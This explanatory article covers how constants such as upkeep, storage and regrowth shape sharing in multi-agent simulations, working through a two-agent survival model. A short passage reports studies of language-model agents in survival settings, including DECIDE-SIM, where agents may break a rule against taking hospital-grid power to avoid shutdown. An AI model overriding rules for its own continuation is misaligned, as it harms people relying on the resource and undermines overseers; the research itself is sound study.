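# How environment parameters affect prosocial behaviour in multi-agent resource-sharing simulations

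## What is a resource-sharing simulation, and which of its numbers does the designer choose?

A resource-sharing simulation is a computer model in which several agents gather something they need, such as food or energy, and may store it, give it away or take it from one another. An agent is a piece of software that receives information about its surroundings and picks an action. Researchers build these models to study cooperation because they can change one number, run the same world again and compare what the agents do.

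Resource-sharing simulations go back to Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell (1996) presented in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents roam a grid on which a generalised resource, "sugar", grows, and they must eat it to survive. The program has no rule for the society as a whole, so what happens at that level results from many agents following simple local rules. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, describes it as the first large-scale agent-based social simulation. He also observes that any such simulation is defined by the values of its constants and the combination of rules in force. The rules determine what an agent can do in a round, and the constants determine how much it gets, keeps and uses up.

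### One round, step by step

*Sugarscape* (Isaac, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which 250 agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites. A site can hold at most 4 units of sugar, and many hold less or none. At the start of each round, every site that is not full gains one unit. The agents then act one at a time, in random order. Each looks north, south, east and west as far as its vision reaches (one to six sites), moves to the nearest free site with the most sugar and collects all of it. It then loses a fixed amount of sugar, its metabolism, which ranges from 1 to 4 units depending on the agent. An agent with no sugar left dies. Otherwise, it keeps the remainder for the next round.

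Agents in this basic version don't give anything away. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023) lists the features that a researcher can switch on, including trade, loans, inheritance and combat, in which an agent kills a member of another tribe and takes its resources. A simulation of sharing needs some way for resources to pass between agents, and the simplest is a step in which agents can give resources away before they eat.

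Suppose that agent A holds 6 units and uses up 3 per round, while agent B holds 2 and uses up 4. A gathers 4 units and B gathers 1, so A now has 10 and B has 3. Without a gift, A ends the round with 7 units and B dies because it is one unit short. If A first gives B 2 units, A ends with 5 and B with 1, and both enter the next round.

Newer simulations add steps to this basic sequence. In the Energy Society (Hansen, Tonini et al., 2026), each round starts with a new set of jobs, which are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy. The agents recommend actions to one another, and then each decides alone whether to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle. The program transfers the donations, marks the answers, splits the reward for each job among the agents that solved it and updates every agent's energy. An agent with no energy shuts down, but a donation can restart it, whereas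 death in Sugarscape is permanent.

### Three kinds of agent

The original Sugarscape agents follow a movement rule that the programmers wrote. When a simulation doesn't prescribe how its agents behave, their behaviour comes from reward, the survival of offspring, or a language model's training and instructions.

Only learning agents depend on reward. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) describe the learning loop in *Collective cooperative intelligence*. The agent observes the state, or whatever part of it is in view. The state is the full description of the world at that moment, such as where everyone stands, how much each holds and which sites are full. The agent takes an action, such as stepping north or giving a gift. It then observes the new state and receives a reward, a number for how desirable the change was. Over many repetitions, the learning procedure adjusts the agent's policy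 so that the agent collects more reward in the long run. The policy maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. At first, the agent can learn only by trial and error. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) start training with entirely random actions and gradually lower the rate of random choice to one in ten.

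The designer also decides how much future rewards count by choosing the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. It shrinks each reward according to how far away it is in time, so the value of a policy is the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Leibo and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a meal ten steps away counts for about 90 per cent of a meal now. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) uses 0.8, at which the same meal counts for about 11 per cent. With a low discount factor, a learning agent gains little from putting food aside or sparing a stock for later.

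Agents under simulated natural selection need no reward. Each keeps the traits it is born with for life and passes them on if it lives long enough and gathers enough to have offspring. In Sugarscape, inherited traits include vision and metabolism, and a simulation of sharing can add a readiness to give. Traits associated with long lives and many descendants become common, even if no agent has a goal. Both parents use up food to have a child, so the food supply also affects behaviour through the number of children. Selection is more like learning than it looks. Barfuss and colleagues point out that a population with a given mix of inherited types corresponds mathematically to a single learner with a given mix of actions.

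Language-model agents make decisions using a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text, which reads a description of the situation and writes a response. Their behaviour depends on that training and on the prompt, the text that the researcher supplies. In these simulations, the prompt supplies the agent's history as a written record, which in the Energy Society covers its last ten rounds. The wording of the prompt is therefore as much a design choice as any constant. Hansen and colleagues run each of their experiments with two goals, one to "maximize your own energy" and one to maximise the total energy of all agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a Sugarscape-style world and prompts that describe the environment and the available actions but give no goal and no instruction to survive. A store of 3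 units changes a learning agent's behaviour through reward, whereas a language model receives it as a number in the prompt, and its effect depends on what the model learned from its training text.

### Equilibria and social dilemmas

When agents share an environment, each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

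In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Leibo and colleagues define this for two agents using four payoffs. Each agent receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect, that is, act selfishly. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and agents have at least one of two reasons to defect: greed (T > R) or fear of exploitation (P > S). In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known case, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0. Defecting earns an agent one unit more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It gives each agent 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

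Agents that share food over hundreds of rounds make many such choices, so Leibo and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of a policy rather than of a single act. They match cooperative and selfish policies against each other over a long run, enter the accumulated payoffs as R, P, T and S, and check the same inequalities. A game that satisfies them is a sequential social dilemma. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these dilemmas into public goods dilemmas, where an individual pays for something that the whole group enjoys, and commons dilemmas, where individuals run down a resource that everyone uses. In both kinds, the payoffs depend on the environment's constants, so changing a constant can create or remove a dilemma.

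### The constants

Kehoe lists the constants of Sugarscape in sixteen numbered entries, and some of the values have no evident reason behind them. For instance, he notes that the amount of sugar given to agents that replace dead ones, between 5 and 25 units, seems to have no special significance.

The term "regrowth" covers different mechanisms. A Sugarscape site gains one unit per round however little is left on it, so an empty site always recovers. A common stock regrows from what the agents leave behind, as the fish in the lake do in GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The sustainable harvest of such a stock is the most the group can take in a round without leaving a smaller stock for the next.

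| Constant | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survival threshold | The amount an agent must hold or obtain to count as surviving | 10 apples (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) |
| Upkeep | The amount an agent uses up in every round merely to stay alive | 1 to 4 units (Sugarscape) |
| Private storage capacity | The most an agent can keep for later | No limit (Sugarscape) |
| Shared storage capacity | The most the group can keep in a joint store | 1, 5 or 15 apples (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) |
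| Starting endowment | What an agent holds before the first round | 5 to 25 units (Sugarscape) |
| Regrowth rate | How fast the resource renews itself between rounds | 1 unit per site (Sugarscape) |
| Collapse point | The level below which a common stock is lost for good | 5 units out of 100 (Piatti and colleagues) |
| Group size | How many agents draw on the supply | 5 (Hansen and colleagues) |
| Number of rounds | How long agents or stock must last | 30 (Hansen and colleagues) |

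### What "survival" means

Threshold and upkeep are easy to confuse because studies use the word "survival" for both. An agent has to reach a threshold only once, but it uses up resources on upkeep every round. In the Ethical Gathering Game of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, where two agents can share apples through a donation box, each needs ten apples and never eats any of them. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) places four language-model agents in a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, where each loses 1 unit of power per turn for 13 turns and is permanently removed if its power runs out.

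Upkeep can vary with an agent's behaviour. Agents in the Energy Society lose energy for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) they generate while thinking and answering. The energy lost is 0.015 times the number of tokens times the square root of the model's size in billions of parameters. For a thousand tokens, a model of size 4 loses 30 units of energy and a model of size 9 loses 45. The designer chooses the formula, but how much energy an agent loses also depends on how many tokens it generates.

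In GovSim, a run "survives" if the fish stock lasts all twelve months. The term does not refer to the agents, who never starve.

Several constants together determine whether every agent can survive. A setting is feasible if some division of the total supply would keep every agent alive. Four agents with an upkeep of 1 unit per round need 52 units over 13 rounds, which have to come from endowments, shared supplies and regrowth.

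### Cooperative, prosocial and ethical

Barfuss and colleagues define cooperation as a group's ability to act together voluntarily toward a common interest, even when selfish behaviour looks more appealing to the individual. Prosocial behaviour is broader and includes any action that benefits other agents, whatever the motive, such as giving, harvesting less or refraining from harm. A gift to a dying agent that can never repay it is prosocial, even though it isn't part of a joint effort. A gift from a learning agent is also prosocial, even if the agent's designer rewards it for giving.

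Ethical behaviour, in these studies, means following a moral rule or value set by the designer. It doesn't always coincide with the other two. In DECIDE-SIM, a power grid supplies hospitals and homes, and the prompt forbids the agents to draw power from it. An agent that shuts down rather than use the grid follows the rule but gives nothing to other agents. If it instead takes power from the grid and gives half to a failing neighbour, it behaves prosocially towards the neighbour but unethically towards the people who rely on the grid.

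### The usual measures

The survival rate is the share of agents alive at the end, or sometimes the share of runs in which the whole group or the stock lasts. Hansen and colleagues report the average number of rounds in which an agent is active and the percentage of runs in which it shuts down at least once. A shutdown counts even if a donation revives the agent in the next round, so both figures can be high.

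Researchers measure prosocial behaviour by counting gifts or trades, or by adding up the amounts. The choice matters because ten gifts of one unit and one gift of ten units have the same total but different counts. Restraint is harder to count. Leibo and colleagues use a game where agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival, and they treat frequent firing as the sign of a selfish policy. Rule violations are simply counted, for example as the number of times an agent taps the forbidden grid. Mohammadi and Yavari also divide gifts and violations by the time the agents were alive, because a group that dies early has less opportunity for either.

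Inequality usually appears as a Gini coefficient. For n agents with holdings x₁ to xₙ it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ),

that is, the differences between all pairs of agents, each pair taken in both directions, divided by twice the number of agents times the total. Take two agents with 8 and 2 units. The difference of 6 enters twice, which makes 12; the divisor is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40; and G is 0.3. With 5 units each, G is 0. If one agent holds all ten, G is 0.5. Epstein and Axtell give 1 as the value when one individual owns everything, but that holds only as a limit for large populations, since the maximum for n agents is (n − 1)/n. Piatti and colleagues report one minus the coefficient, so that a higher figure means more equality.

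Including or excluding dead agents can change G substantially. If one of two agents has starved and the other holds 6 units, G is 0.5 when the dead agent is counted as holding zero, but 0, the score for perfect equality, when it is left out.

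## How do need and storage change what an agent gains by sharing?

An agent that gives food away can't use that food later, but it may keep alive a partner who can help when the giver runs short. Upkeep and storage capacity affect both this loss and this gain, as a model with two agents shows. The model is an illustration, not a published study, and readers can repeat its arithmetic by hand.

In every round, each of two agents finds either 0 or 2 units of food with equal chance, independently of the other. It must eat 1 unit or die. It can carry at most C units into the next round, and anything above that spoils. Both agents start with empty stores. On average, an agent finds exactly the 1 unit it needs per round, so the danger is bad luck rather than a general shortage.

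### No storage

With C = 0, an agent on its own survives a round only if it finds food in that round. Its chance of surviving is 1/2 per round and 1/8 (8/64) over three rounds.

When the two agents share fully, they pool what they find and divide it equally. There are four equally likely outcomes: both find food, only A does, only B does, or neither does. In the first three cases, the pair has at least 2 units and both agents eat. Each agent therefore has a 3/4 chance of surviving one round and a 27/64 chance of surviving three.

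The lucky agent loses nothing by sharing here, because it eats one unit and the other would spoil. Even a purely selfish agent has no reason to keep the second unit, and it has a reason to give it away if its partner may do the same later. There is no social dilemma, because neither agent can gain by refusing to share.

### One unit of storage

With C = 1, an agent that finds food eats one unit and stores the other, which feeds it through one round in which it finds nothing. On its own, it dies if it finds nothing in the first round, when its store is empty, or if it later finds nothing two rounds in a row. Its chance of surviving three rounds is 1/2 × 3/4, or 24/64.

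For a pair that shares fully, the two stores are always both empty or both full, because food comes in twos. Let Pₙ be the chance of surviving n more rounds when the stores are empty and Fₙ the chance when they are full. Then

Pₙ = ½Pₙ₋₁ + ¼Fₙ₋₁

Fₙ = ¼Pₙ₋₁ + ¾Fₙ₋₁

with P₀ = F₀ = 1. From empty stores, the pair breaks even when one agent finds food, fills both stores when both do, and dies when neither does. From full stores, it only has to use its reserve when neither agent finds anything. Working upwards gives P₁ = 3/4, P₂ = 5/8 and P₃ = 35/64.

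| Storage capacity | Three-round survival alone | Three-round survival with full sharing | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 8/64 | 27/64 | 19/64 |
| C = 1 | 24/64 | 35/64 | 11/64 |

One unit of private storage triples a lone agent's chance of survival and cuts the gain from sharing by almost half. Over a longer run of five rounds, a lone agent with a store is more likely to survive (0.250) than an agent with a sharing partner but no store (0.237). Storage only partly replaces sharing, because a store moves food from a good round to a bad one, while a partner moves it from a lucky agent to an unlucky one within the same round, which can help an agent even when its store is empty.

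### Keep the spare unit or give it away?

Storage also means that an agent that gives away a unit loses one it could have saved. Suppose A finds 2 units in the first round and B finds none. After eating, A has one unit to spare. If A keeps it, B dies and A goes on alone with a full store. If A gives it to B, both survive with empty stores and, by assumption, share fully from then on.

The chance that A survives n more rounds after giving is Pₙ. To find the chance after keeping, let Kₙ be the chance that a lone agent with one stored unit survives n more rounds, and Eₙ the same chance for a lone agent with none. An agent with one stored unit either finds food and stays full or uses up its reserve, so Kₙ = ½Kₙ₋₁ + ½Eₙ₋₁. For an agent with none, Eₙ = ½Kₙ₋₁.

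| Rounds left | A keeps the unit | A gives it and both share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.439 |
| 6 | 0.328 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.265 |

Giving is better than keeping only when five or more rounds remain. A's only loss from giving is that it enters the next round without a reserve, whereas its partner can help in every round after that. In a long run, a lone agent's chance of getting through one more round settles at about 0.81, compared with about 0.90 for a sharing pair. This difference compounds until it outweighs the lost reserve.

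The pair does better with the gift at every length. With three rounds left, the expected number of survivors is 0.625 if A keeps the unit and 1.094 if A gives it. Both agents would therefore prefer sharing before they know who will be lucky, but once A has found the food, it does better by keeping it. The agents are the same as in the case with no storage, so raising C from 0 to 1 is enough to create a social dilemma.

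### Reciprocity and the end of the game

An agent's chance of survival after giving depends on what both agents do afterwards. If A gives its unit with five rounds left and neither agent shares again, A's chance of survival is 0.250, compared with 0.406 if it keeps the unit.

A partner who follows its own interest in each round isn't reliable enough either. Both agents can work out that whoever is lucky with four or fewer rounds left will do better by keeping the spare unit. If, after A's gift, each agent gives away only food that would spoil or that it can't use before the game ends, A's chance after giving with five rounds left is 0.307, so A should keep the unit after all. The same reasoning rules out giving with six to eleven rounds left. With twelve left, giving becomes slightly better than keeping, at 0.0945 against 0.0920. If the agents could bind themselves to share, giving would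 be the better choice with as few as five rounds left.

Reasoning this way, from the last round to the first, is called backward induction in game theory. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where payoffs are added up over the rounds, it rules out cooperation in every round. Defecting is best in the last round because nothing comes after it. Since both players will defect then whatever happened before, cooperating in the second-to-last round earns no reward either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) notes that constant mutual defection is the equilibrium when players know the number of rounds in advance, and that researchers often randomise the number to avoid this.

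When the end is random, what matters is how many rounds an agent can expect. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* considers two agents who help each other as long as both do so. Each act of help costs the helper c and gives the partner b, and after every round there is a probability w of another one. The pair can then expect 1/(1 − w) rounds, counting the present one. If the partner is about to die and a one-off payment of a would save it, paying is worthwhile when

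(b − c)/(1 − w) > a.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent should spend up to 4 units to save its partner if w is 0.5, and up to 20 if w is 0.9. The partner doesn't have to return the units or even know they were spent, because the helper benefits from the partnership continuing. A's gift to B in the two-agent model works the same way.

For a learning agent, the discount factor acts much like w. The two values quoted earlier from published simulations, 0.8 and 0.99, correspond to expected horizons of 5 and 100 rounds. In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with the lower factor would give up at most 10 units to rescue its partner, and one with the higher factor would give up to 200. If agents in a simulation let each other starve, the cause may therefore be a low discount factor rather than anything about food.

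Survival also changes the logic of repeated games in another way, since an agent whose partner dies has to carry on alone. Wakeley and Nowak (2019), in *A two-player iterated survival game*, work this out for agents that always cooperate or always defect. In one of their examples, an agent survives a single round with these probabilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | No partner |
|---|---|---|---|
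| Agent cooperates | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Agent defects | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In Wakeley and Nowak's model, a single round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting adds 0.1 to an agent's chance of surviving whatever its partner does. Over three rounds, however, an agent with a cooperative partner has a 0.373 chance of surviving if it cooperates and 0.353 if it defects. Defecting lowers the partner's chance of surviving each round from 0.8 to 0.6, and an agent left alone has only a 0.3 chance of surviving a round. With three or four rounds, cooperating is better only if the partner also cooperates, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. With five or more, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, which Wakeley and Nowak call a Harmony Game. No agent in the model rewards or punishes another, so cooperating becomes better only because an agent is more likely to survive while its partner is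 alive.

This result requires that two cooperators are more likely to get through a round together than any other pair, and more likely than a lone agent. If lone agents do well enough, a longer game can remove the advantage of cooperation. Private storage can make this outcome more likely because it improves a lone agent's chances.

Wakeley and Nowak's agents can't change their behaviour near the end of the game, but those in Salagnac and Wakeley (2021), *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game*, can switch from cooperation to defection. If each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in the last one always improves an agent's own chance of survival. Adding earlier defections stops helping after a certain number, provided that a lone agent's survival chance is below a certain cutoff. In one of their examples, each agent in a cooperative pair has a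 0.97 chance of surviving a round, a defector with a cooperative partner has a 0.99 chance, and a lone agent has a 0.8 chance. For a 50-round game against a partner who always cooperates, their formula gives six as the best number of defections, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the game. Backward induction therefore removes cooperation from the last rounds but can stop before it reaches the first, as it does in the two-agent model.

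*High cost of survival promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2025) gives a rule for the same effect. A defector gets more per round than it would by cooperating, but only until the cooperator it exploits is gone. Let x be how long mutual cooperation lasts and z how long a defector can exploit a cooperator. Unconditional cooperation is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few defectors can't spread, if x/z > T/R, where T is the payoff for exploiting a partner and R is the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the values used earlier (T = 4 and R = 3), mutual cooperation has to last more than one and a third times as long as exploitation.

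### When there is too little to share

So far, an agent that found food has always had enough for two. If C is 0 again but upkeep rises from 1 to 2, a lone agent still has a 1/2 chance of surviving a round, since it finds either nothing or exactly the 2 units it needs. If two agents pool their food and split it equally, each agent's chance of surviving falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because both must find food. When only one does, each gets 1 unit and both starve.

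The change happens abruptly, as soon as upkeep exceeds 1:

| Upkeep, with C = 0 | Survives a round alone | Survives a round with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 0 |

Raising upkeep from 1 to 1.1 makes no difference to an agent on its own, but it turns a gain of 0.25 from sharing into a loss of 0.25. A researcher who tested only upkeep values of 0.5 and 1 would conclude that sharing prevents deaths, but testing only 1.5 and 2 would suggest that it causes them.

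Without storage, each round's supply has to be enough for both agents. At an upkeep of 1, half of all rounds have enough food in total but leave one agent with none, so a transfer can keep that agent alive. At an upkeep of 2, there are no such rounds, because either both agents already have enough or no division can feed both.

Even full sharing cannot always keep both agents alive. At an upkeep of 1, the chance that both agents can survive three rounds is 27/64 without storage and 35/64 with one unit each. A pair that shares fully has exactly these chances of survival. Without storage, it fails in more than half of runs, but no behaviour could have saved both agents in those runs. A low survival rate is therefore poor evidence of selfishness unless one knows in how many runs both agents could have survived.

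In the infeasible case, the harm comes from dividing the food equally, not from generosity itself. If the agents instead tossed a coin whenever there was too little for both and gave the winner all the food, each would again have a 1/2 chance of surviving the round. Agents could also give only what they can spare. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes such need-based transfers, in which individuals help those in need as long as they don't put themselves at risk, and *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* models a version practised by Maasai herders. In the two-agent model without storage, this rule gives each agent a 3/4 chance of survival at an upkeep of 1. At an upkeep of 2, the lucky agent has nothing to spare, so the chance stays at 1/2.

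### What one more unit is worth

All these results follow from how the value of food changes with the amount an agent holds. In the model without storage and with an upkeep of 1, the first unit keeps an agent alive and the second has no value. With storage (C = 1) and three rounds to come, a lone agent that has nothing to eat now dies. One unit gives it a 0.375 chance of surviving, and a second adds only 0.25. Moving a unit from an agent with two to an agent with none therefore raises the expected number of survivors, even if neither ever helps the other again.

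As an agent's need is met, resources bring diminishing returns, with each further unit worth less than the one before. *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation* bases its model of food sharing on this idea because a hunter-gatherer community has to satisfy hunger. A survival threshold is an extreme version. A small gift can keep an agent alive if it is just below the threshold, but the same gift may have no effect further down, as when an agent with no resources and an upkeep of 2 receives a single unit.

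Real needs may not have such a sharp threshold. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* models human behaviour with a "desperation threshold", on the grounds that fitness must be zero for someone without the minimum needed to live and take part in society. Expected fitness should therefore drop quickly at some point as resources run out. This argument supports a steep drop more than an exact cutoff, and the ethnographic work cited in the paper describes a "danger zone". Simulations have an exact cutoff because the program has to test whether the agent has enough.

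*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* reports four experiments in which people could steal from others who were cooperating. They were more likely to steal when their points fell below a threshold that carried a penalty. In the three experiments that also had a condition without a threshold, having the same low number of points had only a weak effect in that condition. The increase in stealing therefore came mainly from the penalty rather than from simply having few points.

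### Risk pooling and the energy-budget rule

The two agents are doing what anthropologists call risk pooling. *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks* describes it as a form of social insurance, in which people accept a small immediate loss to soften later ones. Pooling makes each agent's share of food less variable without changing the average. If N agents find food independently, each with variance σ², and divide it equally, the variance of each share is σ²/N. In the two-agent model, the variance falls from 1 to 1/2.

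Less variation is an advantage only to an agent that can expect to have enough. Behavioural ecologists know this as the energy-budget rule. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out its derivation for a small bird that has to build up enough energy by dusk to live through a winter night. Its reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs more than R. Its chance of survival is

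f = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, that is, the probability of a value no higher than the one in the brackets. If μ is above R, lowering σ raises f, so the bird should choose a steady source of food over a variable one with the same average. If μ is below R, the steady source means almost certain death and the bird should gamble.

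Applied to sharing, the formula shows the model's two regimes in a smoother form. If agents need 10 units to survive and the amount each finds has a standard deviation of 4, an agent that finds 12 units on average has a 69 per cent chance of surviving alone, 76 per cent if it pools with one other agent and 84 per cent in a group of four. For an agent that finds 8 on average, pooling lowers the chance from 31 per cent alone to 24 per cent with one other agent and 16 per cent in a group of four. Pooling reduces the variation in what each agent receives, which protects agents with an average surplus but makes those with an average deficit less likely to survive through a lucky find.

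The two-agent model with an upkeep of 1 is exactly on the border because the mean equals the requirement. Pooling helps in this model because food comes in whole units and an agent with exactly 1 unit survives. It would make no difference if food were normally distributed. When supply and need are closely matched, the result can depend on details such as whether the program tests for "at least" or "more than" the threshold.

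The evidence from animals is mixed. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, offered small birds a choice between constant and variable rewards with the same mean. When the birds were gaining more than enough energy to meet a full day's needs, they preferred the constant reward, as the rule implies. Later reviews that Lim and colleagues discuss found the experimental support weak overall, though the negative results tended to come from larger species, for which a single bad day is less dangerous.

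Lim and colleagues defend the rule by making it gradual. They measure the pressure on an animal as the difference in survival between the variable and the constant option. With a requirement of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.33, the constant option improves survival by about 38 percentage points at a mean of 1.1, by about 6 points at 1.5 and by almost nothing at 2.3. An animal far from the threshold loses little by choosing either option, so its indifference isn't evidence against the rule. The defence is reasonable, but it means that only experiments close to the threshold can test the rule. Similarly, if agents in a sharing simulation have far more than they need, varying their upkeep may have no effect on how much they give, and this is weak evidence of what they would do near starvation.

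*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* found that adults in France and the United Kingdom with few resources were more likely to be at either extreme, strongly avoiding risk or seeking it. A resource threshold would produce this pattern if some poor people are just above it, with a lot to lose, and others are already below it. Averaging over both groups could hide the effect entirely, as can averaging over simulated agents with different stores.

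### The assumptions behind the result

Much of the benefit of sharing in the two-agent model comes from the agents' luck being independent. Let ρ be the correlation between what the two agents find, from −1 (one is lucky exactly when the other isn't) to 1 (both always find the same). With C = 0 and an upkeep of 1, a sharing pair survives a round with probability (3 − ρ)/4. This is 3/4 when luck is independent, but at a correlation of 1 it drops to 1/2, the same as for an agent alone. Sharing can't make up for a drought that hits every agent at once, although food stored beforehand still helps. How a designer places food on the map therefore affects the value of sharing as much as the amount of food does.

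Grinsted, Deutsch and colleagues, in *Evolutionary drivers of group foraging*, raise a related objection to theories that animals feed in groups to make their intake more predictable. They argue that these theories treat variation among individuals and variation among groups separately and leave crucial assumptions unstated. A group's total intake can be very steady while some of its members regularly go hungry. The formula σ²/N applies to an individual only if the group divides its food equally, so it would fail if a dominant agent ate first.

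Reciprocity matters only when an agent loses something by giving. Without storage, a lucky agent loses nothing by giving, even if it never gets anything back. With storage, the advantage of giving at five rounds depends entirely on what the partner does later. To reproduce that advantage, a simulation has to let agents recognise one another, remember what happened or follow a shared rule. Agents that meet a new stranger each round lose what they give and get nothing back.

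A simulation can also tie payoffs directly to scarcity instead of deriving them from survival. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Promote Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs that depend on the state of a resource, n, which runs from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). At n = 1 the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. At n = 0 the payoffs for cooperating and defecting are swapped, so cooperation is better whatever the other agent does. Without network effects, the switch happens at n = 1/2. Such a model is suited to studying how behaviour and environment influence each other over time, but it can't show that scarcity favours cooperation, because that is built into its payoff matrix. When payoffs come from survival, greater need can either raise or lower what an agent gains by sharing. In the two-agent model without storage, an equal split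 raises an agent's chance of survival at an upkeep of 1 and halves it at an upkeep of 2.

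## Does a higher cost of survival make agents share more?

In the two-agent model, a higher upkeep could turn a gain from sharing into a loss. Published simulations also show that a higher upkeep can increase or reduce sharing. Depending on the simulation, an agent that can't meet its upkeep may lose a point, die, or go bankrupt under a rule stated in its prompt.

### Sharing under resource pressure

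In *Emergence and Evolution of Cooperation Under Resource Pressure*, Pereda, Zurro and colleagues (2017) model food sharing among hunter-gatherers with two main constants. In each period, an agent finds one unit of food with probability p, and it starves unless it has more than a fraction e of a unit. Agents cannot store food. An agent that finds food gives a fixed fraction of it to one agent that has none, even if this leaves the giver with too little. Agents differ in the fraction they give and in whether they prefer generous or selfish recipients.

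Agents in this model don't die when they starve, so the population never shrinks. An agent's fitness is the number of periods in which it had enough to eat. At the end of each generation, each agent looks at a sample of other agents and copies the strategy of the most successful one if that agent did better than it did. Occasionally an agent picks a new strategy at random, but a strategy spreads only because others copy it.

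Pereda and colleagues first ran 3,000 combinations of constants, with 100 to 500 agents, generations of 10 to 50 periods, and p and e between 0 and 1. They then used a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to estimate how much each constant helped predict the agents' strategies. The chance of finding food accounted for 37 per cent of the total importance and the amount needed for 25 per cent. None of the other five constants reached 10 per cent. For the main experiment, they used 300 agents and varied p and e from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, with 30 runs for each of the 49 combinations.

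When food is easy to find and agents need little, almost every strategy does well, so giving drifts up or down at random. Under moderate pressure, agents come to keep what they need and give away the rest, preferring recipients who are generous themselves. When food is rare and agents need a lot, selection favours giving little, but no strategy does well enough to last, so the population keeps switching between strategies.

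Some arithmetic for 300 agents shows why the middle range is different:

- **p = 0.8, e = 0.2.** On average, 240 agents find food and 60 don't. Any gift between 0.2 and 0.8 of a unit feeds both giver and recipient, so selection can hardly tell a generous agent from a moderate one.
- **p = 0.5, e = 0.4.** Half the agents find food. If each gives half of its unit to a different agent, all 300 can eat instead of 150. A gift below 0.4 doesn't feed the recipient by itself, and a gift above 0.6 starves the giver.
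- **p = 0.2, e = 0.8.** Only 60 agents find food, and each has 0.2 of a unit to spare. Their combined surplus of 12 units could feed at most 15 more agents, so even perfect sharing would leave 225 hungry.

The moderate regime runs along the diagonal of the grid, where p and e are roughly equal. Since p is also the average amount of food per agent, the supply here is about enough for everyone. Organised sharing therefore appears near the border between feasible and infeasible settings. At the lower end of the diagonal, however, the sharing rule is a tighter limit than the supply. If p and e are both 0.2, the 60 finders have about enough food for all 300 agents, but each can help only one other, so no more than 120 can eat.

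Hunger would have a different effect if it removed agents from the population. Pereda and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out death by starvation. An agent that goes hungry in nine periods out of ten still survives to the next generation, when it can copy a more successful agent.

### How death turns upkeep into a filter

In simulations where agents die and have children, upkeep affects which inherited behaviours spread, because it helps determine which agents run out of resources and which save enough to have a child. Children take the space and food that dead agents leave behind.

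The table shows how upkeep affects this process, using the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0). It gives the change in an agent's store per round, which is its payoff minus its upkeep, at three levels of upkeep.

| Agent and partner | Payoff | Upkeep 0.5 | Upkeep 2 | Upkeep 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 3 | +2.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Cooperator with defector | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
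| Defector with cooperator | 4 | +3.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Defector with defector | 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

Upkeep takes the same amount off every payoff, so defecting keeps its advantage of one unit. A learning agent that looked only at the next payoff would have no reason to change its behaviour. Upkeep does change which pairs earn enough to survive. At an upkeep of 0.5, two defectors can survive indefinitely. At 2, they slowly starve while two cooperators build up a surplus, and at 3.5 the cooperators starve as well. A pair of cooperators outlasts a pair of defectors at any upkeep above 1, but can survive indefinitely only if upkeep is at most 3.

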